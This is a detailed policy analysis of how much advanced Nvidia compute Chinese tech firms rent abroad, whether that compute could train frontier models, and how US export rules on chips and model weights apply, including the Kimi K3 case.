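Alibaba and Tencent both run public cloud regions abroad, which are groups of data centers where any business can rent machines. Alibaba's locations include Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Japan, Dubai and the United States. Most machines in these regions are ordinary servers for websites, storage and databases. The existence of a region is therefore weak evidence that it has advanced AI chips, and even weaker evidence that it has chips reserved for Alibaba's Qwen team or Tencent's Hunyuan team.

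The best chips are probably not in data centers that Alibaba and Tencent own themselves, because the 2023 license requirement also covers the ones they own abroad. Those data centers could still have older chips that the companies bought before the requirement took effect, but the reported Blackwells belong to operators such as Datasection and Megaspeed.

Rented chips can also serve cloud customers. Apex's immediate parent is Cloud Intelligence (Cayman) Holding, which, judging by its name, belongs to Alibaba's cloud arm, and the New York Times reported that Alibaba's customers could use the Megaspeed chips too. Datasection called its client a cloud-service provider. The number of chips a company rents abroad is therefore the most its model developers can use there, and they may have far fewer.

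For Alibaba, the Megaspeed records point to projects in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Apex's Singapore address is not evidence of chips there.

Tencent has set aside $150 million for its first Middle Eastern data center, in Saudi Arabia, and plans a third Japanese one, in Osaka, according to the research firm Forrester. Forrester describes both as part of Tencent's public cloud and mentions no accelerators. The whole Saudi budget would buy only about 2,200 Blackwells at the Malaysian price. Renting chips was also harder in the United Arab Emirates than in Southeast Asia, because Emirati operators already needed US licenses for their chips.

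None of these accounts documents advanced accelerators for either company in Saudi Arabia, Dubai or the United States, so no number can be given for those places.

### How many chips each company has

| Company and place | Operator | Chips | Value | Stage and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, Osaka and Sydney | Datasection | A large part of 15,000 Blackwells | Over $1.2 billion | Contracted; some reportedly in use in Osaka, December 2025 | Wccftech, Benzinga |
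| Tencent, Southeast Asia | Oracle | About 100,000, type unknown | $7 billion over five years | Reportedly signed, October 2026; delivery unconfirmed | Patrizio |
| Tencent, Indonesia | Nscale | About 6,000 GB300s | Unknown | Reportedly leased, 2026 | Press reports |
| Tencent, Saudi Arabia | Tencent | Accelerators unknown | $150 million | Planned | Forrester |
| Alibaba, Johor | Speedmatrix, at YTL's site | Number unknown | Unknown | In use, according to five people; reported November 2026 | Stanciuc |
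| Alibaba, site unknown | Megaspeed | 2,248 modules, probably 17,984 H200s | $445 million | Contract entry, 2024 or 2025 | The Straits Times |
| Alibaba, site unknown | Megaspeed | 615 modules and 440 systems, up to 76,000 Blackwells | $3.64 billion in deposits | Contract entries, March 2025 | The Straits Times |
| Alibaba, site unknown | Megaspeed | 44,820 petaflops, probably 17,928 GB300s | $1.1 billion | Due February 2026; delivery unconfirmed | The Straits Times |
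| Alibaba, Indonesia | Megaspeed | 625 systems, perhaps 5,000 chips | About $340 million | Contract entry, 2024 or 2025 | The Straits Times |

Alibaba probably contracted for 36,000 to 78,000 chips through Megaspeed. The lower figure counts only the H200s and GB300s for which an agreement with Apex matches a hardware order. The higher figure counts every chip in Megaspeed's listed orders, on the assumption that all of them were for Alibaba. It excludes the rest of the March 2025 deposits because no listed purchase corresponds to them. The number of chips running now is unknown. The best available estimate is that 7,000 to 14,000 were running in late 2024.

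Tencent's contracts cover up to 121,000 chips, but 100,000 of those are in the Oracle deal. The other contracts cover at most 21,000. The reports are evidence of use only for the "thousands" of chips in Osaka, and the 2026 deliveries cast some doubt even on those.

The evidence is stronger for Alibaba than for Tencent. Corporate records document the pledge and the advance payment, and Reuters has seen the operator's contract entries. Datasection itself announced the chips in the other case, but only unnamed sources have linked them to Tencent. The evidence in both cases is weaker than the loan agreement for ByteDance's chips in Norway.

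The press reports come closer to King's lowest estimate of 670,000 H100 equivalents when all three companies are counted together. If each Blackwell counts as 2.3 H100s and each of Oracle's chips as one, the highest totals are about 130,000 for ByteDance, 109,000 for Alibaba and 148,000 for Tencent. The sum is 387,000, a little under 60 percent of King's figure, and it includes many chips that operators may never have installed.

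## Whether the chips abroad can train frontier models, and whether they do

The 36,000 B200s planned for ByteDance in Malaysia could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations in three months. That is a little under half the training compute (the total number of operations in a training run) of the largest run that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, has estimated. It is harder to establish whether ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent train their main models abroad, because the most direct evidence is a 2025 newspaper report that relied on two unnamed people.

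### From chips to training compute

Multiplying four numbers gives the training compute:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so they achieve only a share of their peak speed. A B200's peak is 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. At 16 bits, a common precision for training, it is half that, or 2.25 × 10¹⁵. If ByteDance's planned cluster achieved 35 percent of this for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, it would perform:

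36,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The 15,000 Blackwell chips that Datasection announced for Osaka and Sydney would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the same assumptions.

The 35 percent may be optimistic. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a range of 15 to 35 percent to estimate the training costs of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. That range is lower than Epoch AI's usual one because the paper assumes the companies used H800s, which have slower memory and connections than H100s. B200s don't have those limitations, but a poorly built network or frequent breakdowns could still lower the share.

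| Chips | Precision | Share of peak | Days | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36,000 B200s | 16 bits | 35% | 90 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 36,000 B200s | 16 bits | 15% | 90 | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| 36,000 B200s | 8 bits | 35% | 90 | 4.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 36,000 B200s | 16 bits | 35% | 270 | 6.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 36,000 B200s | 8 bits | 35% | 270 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 15,000 B200s | 16 bits | 35% | 90 | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| 15,000 B200s | 16 bits | 15% | 90 | 4 × 10²⁵ |

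Running at 15 percent of peak performance, 36,000 chips do about as much work as 15,000 well-run ones. How well the operator and its tenant run the cluster therefore matters as much as most of the uncertainty about the number of chips.

Training at 8 bits instead of 16 doubles the chips' peak speed, but the real gain is smaller because engineers keep some steps at 16 bits to avoid errors, and with faster arithmetic the chips sit idle waiting for data more of the time. Chinese developers already know how to train at 8 bits, since MiniMax trained its M2 model that way.

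Total training compute grows in proportion to the length of the run. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. But Epoch AI also finds economic reasons not to go beyond about nine months, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods and finish with a better model. A nine-month run would also occupy the whole cluster, so a company that wants a new flagship model every few months could rarely do one.

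### How that compares with leading models

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its size and the amount of text it learned from, using a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Many large models use only some of their weights, called active weights, to process each token. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per active weight. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more operations, so training takes about six operations per active weight for each token.

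The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the K2 model, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That implies about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. The planned Malaysian cluster could do that much computation in about 29 hours. Even the 2,304 B200s in Norway, ByteDance's best-documented chips abroad, could do it in 19 days.

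*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion weights, 33 billion of them active, that was planned around 512 B200s running for about 70 days. At 35 percent of peak, that comes to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. ByteDance's planned cluster would have 70 times as many chips.

Epoch AI has also estimated the training compute of many larger models. Its figures for GPT-4o and GLM-4-Plus are low-precision estimates.

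| Model | Developer | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI, China | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei, China | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| GLM-4-Plus | Z.ai, China | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI, US | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | xAI, US | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | xAI, US | 5 × 10²⁶ |

A 90-day run on the planned Malaysian cluster would therefore use far more compute than the estimates for these Chinese models, and a little under half the estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, and the Malaysian run would be less than 5 percent of that. However, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in a summary that includes data from July 2026, so either growth has slowed or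 developers no longer reveal enough for an estimate.

Training compute is also only a rough guide to a model's capability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its speculative guess for o1, the OpenAI model that R1 came close to on some tests, is ten times higher. The article suggests that ByteDance's Doubao Pro, by contrast, performs worse than one would expect from its training compute.

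Developers can reduce the compute they need in several ways, one of which is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI thinks distillation can cut the compute needed severalfold, though probably not tenfold, and warns that distilled models may do better on tests than in general use. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and by 14 months at most. The planned Malaysian cluster looks too small to match the largest American training runs of late 2026, but large enough to train a model with close to frontier capability.

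### Experiments, reinforcement learning and inference

The calculation so far covers only the final run, the one that produces the released model. Developers spend much more on the work around it. They try out ideas on smaller models, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending on compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and Denain and Wu compared this with the estimated cost of the companies' final runs. They had already made a similar estimate for OpenAI in 2024:

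| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

A 90-day final run would use a quarter of a cluster's annual compute, slightly more than the share MiniMax uses for final runs and much more than OpenAI's. Serving users also takes compute. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If ByteDance used half the compute of its Malaysian chips for inference and 10 to 23 percent of the rest for final runs, those runs would total only 4 × 10²⁵ to 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

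ByteDance doesn't have to divide each cluster this way. It could run experiments on older or Chinese-made chips in China, where it has most of its computing, and keep the foreign cluster free for the final run. Adapting its software would take some time, because a program tuned for one maker's chips rarely works as well on another's. But an estimate based on OpenAI's habits is still probably too low for a company with plenty of other chips but few Blackwells.

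In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and learns from the graded results. Most of the work is inference, which uses only a small share of the chips' peak computing speed. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent in their main text and less in their appendix. At 10 percent, 36,000 B200s would perform 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. But the attempts don't all have to run in one cluster. A distant site needs updated weights from time to time and sends back text, which is far less data than the weights. Even a few hundred rented chips, too few to train a large model from scratch, can therefore help improve one.

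Generating synthetic training data is just as easy to spread across sites. Both kinds of work make small foreign sites more valuable to a developer than their training compute alone would make them.

American developers have far more compute than ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have abroad. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind about 1.6 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million. ByteDance's 36,000 planned B200s are equivalent to 83,000 H100s, less than 5 percent of OpenAI's total. The highest counts for the three Chinese companies abroad total 387,000 H100 equivalents, almost exactly what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2024.

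Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The Malaysian hardware would cost about a quarter of that, and ByteDance would pay for it over several years.

### Whether the chips form one cluster

The formula treats all the chips as a single machine. They come close to that only if one fast network connects them and one customer can use them all. The following figures assume both, along with 16-bit precision, 35 percent of peak and 90 days:

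| Deployment | Stage | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Malaysia: 36,000 B200s | Planned; delivery unconfirmed | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| ByteDance, Norway: 2,304 B200s | Contracted; reportedly in use | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Alibaba, site unknown: 17,928 GB300s | Contracted; delivery unconfirmed | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Alibaba, site unknown: 17,984 H200s | Contracted; delivery unconfirmed | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Tencent, Japan and Australia: up to 15,000 Blackwells | Contracted; some reportedly in use | Up to 9 × 10²⁵ |
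| Tencent, Southeast Asia: about 100,000 chips | Reportedly signed; delivery unconfirmed | 2.7 × 10²⁶ if all are H100s |

The assumption is weakest for Tencent. Zuhair reports in *China’s Tencent Gains Access to the “Banned” NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 AI Chips* that the B200s and B300s Datasection operates are in several facilities, mainly in Japan and Australia. Tencent rents only some of them. If Datasection divided the chips evenly between Osaka and Sydney, neither site could perform more than about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Oracle's chips for Tencent are in data centers across Southeast Asia, and the number at the largest one is not public.

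Tanna and Christy describe the plan for ByteDance as about 500 systems "in Malaysia", which could mean one building or several. Nvidia sells these racks to developers who want to connect many of them for training, so a single large cluster is plausible, but they also run large models for users. Aolani wants to serve other customers too, and ByteDance could not use any racks it assigns to them for a training run.

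A developer can split a training run between sites if very fast lines connect them. In the simplest method, each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own part of the data. The sites then exchange their proposed changes to the weights and average them, so the copies stay identical. If the model has a trillion weights and each change takes two bytes, every exchange moves about 2,000 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a line that carries 100 gigabits per second.

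The computation between exchanges takes much less time. Suppose the model has 100 billion active weights and processes 100 million tokens between exchanges. By the rule for training compute, that takes 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about two seconds on 36,000 B200s. The chips would therefore be idle for almost the whole run.

Developers can reduce the waiting by laying many parallel lines, which is practical between buildings in Johor but very expensive between Osaka and Sydney, almost 8,000 kilometers apart. They can also let each site train alone for longer between exchanges, at the risk of a slightly worse model. If the sites exchanged changes only after every 200 updates, they would train for about seven minutes between transfers of less than three minutes, and could do much of each transfer in the background.

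Leading developers already split training runs across multiple clusters. Epoch AI reports that Google did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5. But Google has its own data centers and long-distance network, whereas a company renting from several small operators would have to arrange the connections between them. ByteDance and Tencent have the engineers to attempt this, but training in one large cluster is much simpler.

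### Reports of training in Southeast Asia

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia. Two people with direct knowledge told the newspaper that training abroad had increased steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia made for China. A data center operator in Singapore called the region "an obvious choice" because it had the chips and the practice was legal. The Irish Times republished the article in full as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025).

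This is good evidence that the two companies did some training abroad. The sources had direct knowledge, and their account fits what is known of Alibaba's leases from Megaspeed and ByteDance's from Aolani. The article is much weaker evidence of how much training they did there, because it does not identify the sites, the number of chips or the versions of Qwen and Doubao. "Training" could mean months of work on a new model or a few days adjusting a finished one. Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to the newspaper, and the operator had a reason to advertise the region.

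The article also reports that Chinese companies were increasingly using Chinese chips for inference. Inference can run on weaker chips, while a long training run gains more from Nvidia's speed, networking and software. A company with a limited number of Nvidia chips would therefore keep them for training where it could.

Later reports on the three companies' leases describe contracts and hardware rather than the training of particular Seed, Qwen or Hunyuan models. The closest is the Wall Street Journal's March 2026 account of the Malaysian plan, which lists AI research and development outside China as one of ByteDance's purposes. This describes only intended use, and the research could include work for video apps as well as language models. The case that Tencent trains models abroad is mostly inferred from the type of chip it reportedly rented. Zuhair, citing the Financial Times, reports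 that an analyst at Bernstein Research thought Chinese firms might prefer renting Blackwells abroad even if they could buy H200s at home. Firms could also prefer faster chips for inference.

A strong Chinese model doesn't show that its developer used chips abroad. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, entirely on Chinese-made chips, Fortune (2026) reports. The Financial Times' sources also described DeepSeek as an exception that trained in China, using Nvidia chips it had bought before the export bans. But in February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced AI chip, according to Chiacu of Reuters. Both accounts could be true if DeepSeek had smuggled the newer chips into China, as The Information had reported.

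### Work that has to stay in China

Chinese law requires some training to be done in China, regardless of which chips are available abroad. Industry insiders told the Financial Times that the large technology companies are not allowed to move private data out of the country. If a Chinese bank wants Alibaba to fine-tune a Qwen model on its customer records, Alibaba has to do so in China.

Chinese law restricts sending personal information abroad but does not ban it outright. Rules issued in March 2024 by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, require a company to pass a government security assessment before it sends the personal information of more than a million people abroad in a year. The threshold is 10,000 people for sensitive information such as medical or financial records. Douyin, Taobao and WeChat each have hundreds of millions of users, so any useful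 collection of their data would exceed these limits, and passing an assessment for a training run in Malaysia would be slow and uncertain.

These limits affect the stages of a language model's development differently. The first stage uses mostly public text, such as web pages, books and code, which a company can copy to Malaysia or collect there. That makes it the easiest stage to move. It also gains the most from better chips, because it needs the largest cluster. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming is easy to move too, because the tasks needn't contain personal data. Training on Doubao users' conversations would have to stay in China unless ByteDance removed whatever could identify the users.

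The same limits apply to the recommender systems behind Douyin and Taobao, which learn from what individual users watch and buy. ByteDance and Alibaba therefore can't move much of the recommendation work for Chinese users to their foreign chips. They can use those chips to process foreign users' data, subject to the laws where those users live.

ByteDance could train the basic version of a model on public text in Malaysia, then copy its weights to China and continue training there on Chinese users' data. The data limits would then require very little of a general-purpose model's development to take place in China, because the most expensive stage could still run on rented Blackwells abroad.

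### How much of the capacity foreign users could fill

Besides training, the main explanation for the clusters is that they serve customers abroad. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance also used Southeast Asian data centers to serve overseas customers while trying to win more of the global cloud market. It is unclear whether that demand could use the capacity of tens of thousands of Nvidia Blackwell chips.

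A rough calculation suggests that text chat alone would not keep ByteDance's 36,000 B200s busy. When a model answers a user, it performs about two operations per active weight for each token, a third of what training requires. If ByteDance ran a model with 100 billion active weights on all the chips at 10 percent of peak speed, the cluster could process about 3.5 trillion tokens a day. Ten million people who each used 10,000 tokens a day, or several long conversations, would need only about 3 percent of that.

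Other services need far more computing. An AI agent that writes software may read and produce millions of tokens in an afternoon, and generating a few seconds of video takes much more computing than generating a page of text. ByteDance's foreign businesses include video generation, and TikTok's recommender system serves a huge audience outside China. A company also needs enough chips for its busiest hour, so many would be idle at other times. Growth in these services could plausibly fill a large part of the Malaysian cluster, so its size alone doesn't show that ByteDance wants it for training.

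The same chips could also be used for both training and inference. A developer can use a cluster for a large training run and then turn most of it over to inference when the model is ready, or use idle inference chips for reinforcement learning at night. ByteDance's reported plan includes both research and foreign customers, which fits shared use better than a permanent division. A record of how the chips were used over several months would distinguish training from inference, but only the operator and ByteDance are likely to have one.

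### Kimi K3

The most closely examined case of a Chinese model and chips abroad involves another company, Moonshot AI. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, whose benchmark scores came close to those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within days Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Kratsios, according to *White House* (Stan, 2026).

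Moonshot and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters about the accusations, Chiacu writes. Kratsios used the word "likely" and did not say that the government knew what Moonshot had done with the chips in Thailand. His post also leaves the legal position uncertain, because buying the servers would have required a license but renting them generally would not have.

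Press reports supported part of the claim. Three people told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. According to The Next Web, a person familiar with Moonshot confirmed to Bloomberg that the company could access Blackwells through Southeast Asia, but did not say whether it rented or bought them. None of these people is reported to have said that K3 was trained in Thailand.

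Bloomberg also reported that Moonshot had trained K3 on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips supplied by Alibaba, one of Moonshot's largest investors. Several sources identified the chips as H200s. Alibaba denied providing H200s but did not deny the arrangement, and it declined to say which chips they were.

If they were H200s, which have the same peak arithmetic speed as H100s, the cluster could have performed about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 35 percent of peak. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's published description of the model, lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active. Training K3 on the 15.5 trillion tokens that Moonshot used for K2 would have taken about 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The cluster could have handled more than five times as many tokens in those 90 days. Moonshot therefore didn't need Blackwells to train a model of this size, although they would have made the work faster and helped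 with reinforcement learning.

Judging by K3, a Chinese developer can come close to the frontier with relatively little hardware. In 16-bit arithmetic, 20,000 H200s are equivalent to about 8,800 B200s. That is a quarter of the number planned for ByteDance in Malaysia and less than Alibaba's contracts with Megaspeed cover. It is also less than Tencent's contracts with Datasection cover, if Tencent has most of the 15,000 chips. But hardware alone isn't enough. According to The Next Web, some people inside Alibaba were disappointed that Moonshot had produced a better model than Alibaba's Qwen team with similar resources.

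The case also affected companies that rented chips openly. Stanciuc reports that a few days after Kratsios's post, BIS's enforcement arm began listing the countries where Chinese firms used Nvidia chips remotely, although such use was still legal. According to The Information, Moonshot wanted more Blackwells for K4, a significantly larger model.

In November 2026 Moonshot did respond to a separate report about its chips. Bloomberg had seen financing documents that described a deal, signed in August, for Moonshot to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in western China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moonshot disputed the documents and said it had no business relationship with the servers' owner. The denial doesn't cover Thailand. Thirty-two standard servers hold only 256 chips, which would have contributed little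 to a model like K3, and Moonshot had released K3 before the reported deal.

The location of Alibaba's 20,000 chips matters far more, and it is unknown. The Next Web notes that Chinese cloud companies have sometimes rented restricted chips abroad and leased them to customers in China. Megaspeed's records point to a similar number of H200s for Alibaba, 17,984, but that doesn't establish that they are the same chips. If Moonshot trained K3 on chips in Malaysia, then chips Alibaba leased abroad have already been used to train a model close to the frontier. If the chips were in China, K3 is evidence of what a Chinese developer can train on chips inside the country.

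## Whether models trained abroad escape control

If ByteDance rented 36,000 B200s in Johor and trained a closed language model with a trillion weights on them for 90 days, the training would use about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations. No report shows that it has done this, but the cluster it planned with Aolani would be large enough.

Whether a model trained abroad escapes a government's control depends on what the government wants to control. Control over the chips means being able to observe and stop the training run. Control over the weights means deciding who gets a copy of them, and control over use means deciding who may run the model and for what. A government can have one of these without the others. Malaysia could cut the power to a data center in Johor, but if ByteDance had already copied the weights to Beijing, people there could still use the model.

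### What others could see and stop during training

The data center's operator would be the first to notice a training run, from the steady load on its chips, and could shut the servers down within minutes. The operator probably wouldn't know what the model was for or how capable it was.

Nvidia doesn't supervise the tenants' work, and in August 2025 it said that its chips contain no kill switch. It can refuse to sell the operator more chips, but that wouldn't stop a training run on chips the operator already has.

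Malaysia has mostly monitored hardware. In March 2025, then trade minister Zafrul Aziz said that Washington had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips and that he had formed a task force to tighten the rules for data centers (Fortune, 2025). Washington worried that servers would be diverted elsewhere. Three months later, Malaysia's trade ministry was looking into reports about Chinese use of Nvidia chips in the country. It said that circumventing export controls was illegal, but that AI servers were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that data centers "are free to make their own commercial decisions" (Fortune, 2025). Renting servers to a Chinese company did not circumvent the American controls of the time, so the ministry had no obvious reason to stop a training run.

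The U.S. government may raise concerns only after a model is released. Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot only after Kimi K3 came out. Under the November 2026 rule, the operator of a cluster this large needs a license, so BIS should learn of the lease before a training run begins if the operator applies.

Stopping a training run late achieves little, because developers regularly save the unfinished model in case of a breakdown. Each copy holds the weights and the other data needed to resume training, often about 14 bytes per weight. For a trillion weights that is 14,000 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can move in a little over three hours. If ByteDance sent a copy home every night and the operator shut the cluster down on day 60, two-thirds of the way through training, ByteDance would lose less than a day's work and could finish elsewhere. The remaining third would take about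 four months on 20,000 H200s, the number that Alibaba reportedly supplied to Moonshot.

### Moving a trillion weights

The finished file is smaller, because it doesn't need the extra numbers. Its size depends on how precisely ByteDance stores each weight, and the transfer time follows from the size:

seconds = gigabytes × 8 ÷ line speed in gigabits per second

| Storage per weight | File size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 | At 100 |
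|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 7 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 16 bits | 2,000 GB | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 160 seconds |

These times assume that ByteDance has the whole line to itself. International connections are often slower, but even at 0.1 gigabits per second the 8-bit file would reach China in less than a day. It would also fit on a pocket-sized drive.

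At least one Chinese company has used hard drives to move AI data across borders. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in Malaysia and planned to build a model there and bring it home. According to a passage of the article quoted on Slashdot, the engineers returned with several hundred gigabytes of data, including the model's weights.

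The Chinese company's engineers had split the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs. The company rented through a Kuala Lumpur firm with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent, because this was expected to attract less scrutiny. An official who checked the customer's registration would have seen a Malaysian firm. The case shows how a model can leave Malaysia, but Huang and Lin don't name the Chinese company, so the case doesn't show that ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent has moved a model this way.

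An operator could try to detect a network transfer by monitoring outgoing traffic. If ten million people each received 10,000 tokens a day from the Johor cluster, at about four bytes per token, the replies would total 400 gigabytes a day. The 8-bit file equals two and a half days of this traffic, so a sudden transfer would stand out. But ByteDance could spread the transfer over a month or hide it among generated videos, which take up far more data than text. To prevent the transfer, the operator would have to cap all outgoing data, which a tenant paying for the whole cluster would have little reason to accept.

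Locks, passwords and encryption protect a model's weights from thieves, but they don't stop ByteDance from copying its own weights to China. The company can then adapt the software and run the model there on another maker's chips.

### The American attempt to control weights

The United States briefly had a rule for this situation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have rationed chips by country and also added entry 4E091 to the US export control list. This entry covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Sending such weights to any country would have required a license, with exceptions for trusted recipients.

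BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations because it saw no point in controlling weaker models, which were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers. It worried that even one leak of a stronger model might be impossible to reverse, since anyone can copy weights with basic computer equipment.

The rule would have covered the Johor model even though a Chinese company had trained it in Malaysia. American export law can cover foreign goods made with American technology, and BIS extended this principle to model weights. The law firm Hogan Lovells' guide to the rule, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, explains that BIS treated advanced chips as a "major component" of the plant that produced the weights. ByteDance would have passed 10²⁶ operations after about 41 days. From then on it would have needed a license to send the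 weights to Beijing, and BIS would presumably have refused, as it would for nearly every destination outside the United States and 18 partners such as Japan and Norway. Further training on Chinese chips would not have exempted the model.

The rule could have applied even inside the data center, because the EAR can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country. BIS exempted employees of companies based in the United States or the partner countries, but not ByteDance's employees. ByteDance might therefore have needed a license to give a Chinese engineer in Johor access to the file.

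The rule would not have covered most Chinese models. GLM-4-Plus, the largest Chinese model in Epoch AI's estimates, reached a little over a third of the threshold. ByteDance's 2,304 chips in Norway would need about 21 months to reach the threshold. BIS also exempted any closed model that was less capable than the best model available for download, so each strong model that Alibaba or Moonshot released for download could have exempted some closed models.

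Enforcement would also have been difficult. Developers could classify their own models, so ByteDance would have had to count the operations used in training, conclude that it needed a license and apply for one before copying the file. BIS could have punished a violation it discovered, for example by putting ByteDance on the Entity List, but it had no way to block the transfer.

The rule also did not restrict access to models over the internet. BIS wanted to control where weights were stored while letting people everywhere use the models. ByteDance could have kept the weights in Johor and let users in China query the model there without facing any new license requirement for it. This was a larger gap than the threshold for anyone mainly worried about how Chinese organizations use a model.

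Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its officials not to enforce it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS issued three guidance documents at the same time, which the research firm Kharon describes as a narrower effort aimed at China's access. The rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded it, noting that it "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 among the provisions removed. BIS kept the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made advanced chips, so American law still covers the chips in Johor but no longer restricts the export of model weights from there.

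### What US law reaches now

No current US export rule appears to require a license for ByteDance to copy the Johor model to China. The November 2026 rule controls computing, not model weights. Under BIS's old position on cloud services, the operator is not the exporter of the results its customer takes away. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the agency narrowed this position but did not abandon it entirely.

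If ByteDance had instead trained the model in Texas on chips rented from Oracle, the EAR would generally cover it, because the EAR applies to most unpublished technology located in the United States, whoever owns it. Even then, ByteDance could probably send an ordinary commercial model to China without a license now that 4E091 is gone. It would need a license if the recipient were on the Entity List, as Alibaba's subsidiary Apex is, or if it knew that the model was for certain weapons or for military intelligence.

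BIS could still regulate transfers of model weights indirectly, by attaching conditions to an operator's license. For example, it could approve a Chinese tenant only if the operator limited outgoing data or reported large transfers. An operator that broke these conditions would risk its chip supply, but the conditions would not give BIS authority over weights already copied to Beijing.

Washington also has some control over the use of these models within the United States. Since 2019 the Commerce Department has had the power to ban technology from countries it calls foreign adversaries, and in 2024 it used that power to stop sales of the Russian antivirus software Kaspersky. It could ban a ByteDance chatbot in the same way, wherever the company trained the model.

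### When the developer publishes the weights

ByteDance could also publish the model for anyone to download, as Alibaba has done with many Qwen models. American export controls generally don't cover published technology, and 4E091 likewise excluded published models. If BIS had enforced that entry, ByteDance could have avoided the license requirement for the Johor model by publishing it.

BIS knew this and accepted it for the time being. In January 2025 it knew of no published model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. Small companies could build products on them, and independent researchers could test them for dangers. The agency also allowed developers to train a published model further without bringing it under the rule, as long as the extra training stayed within 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the total, whichever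 was higher. On the planned Malaysian cluster, 2 × 10²⁵ operations would take about eight days.

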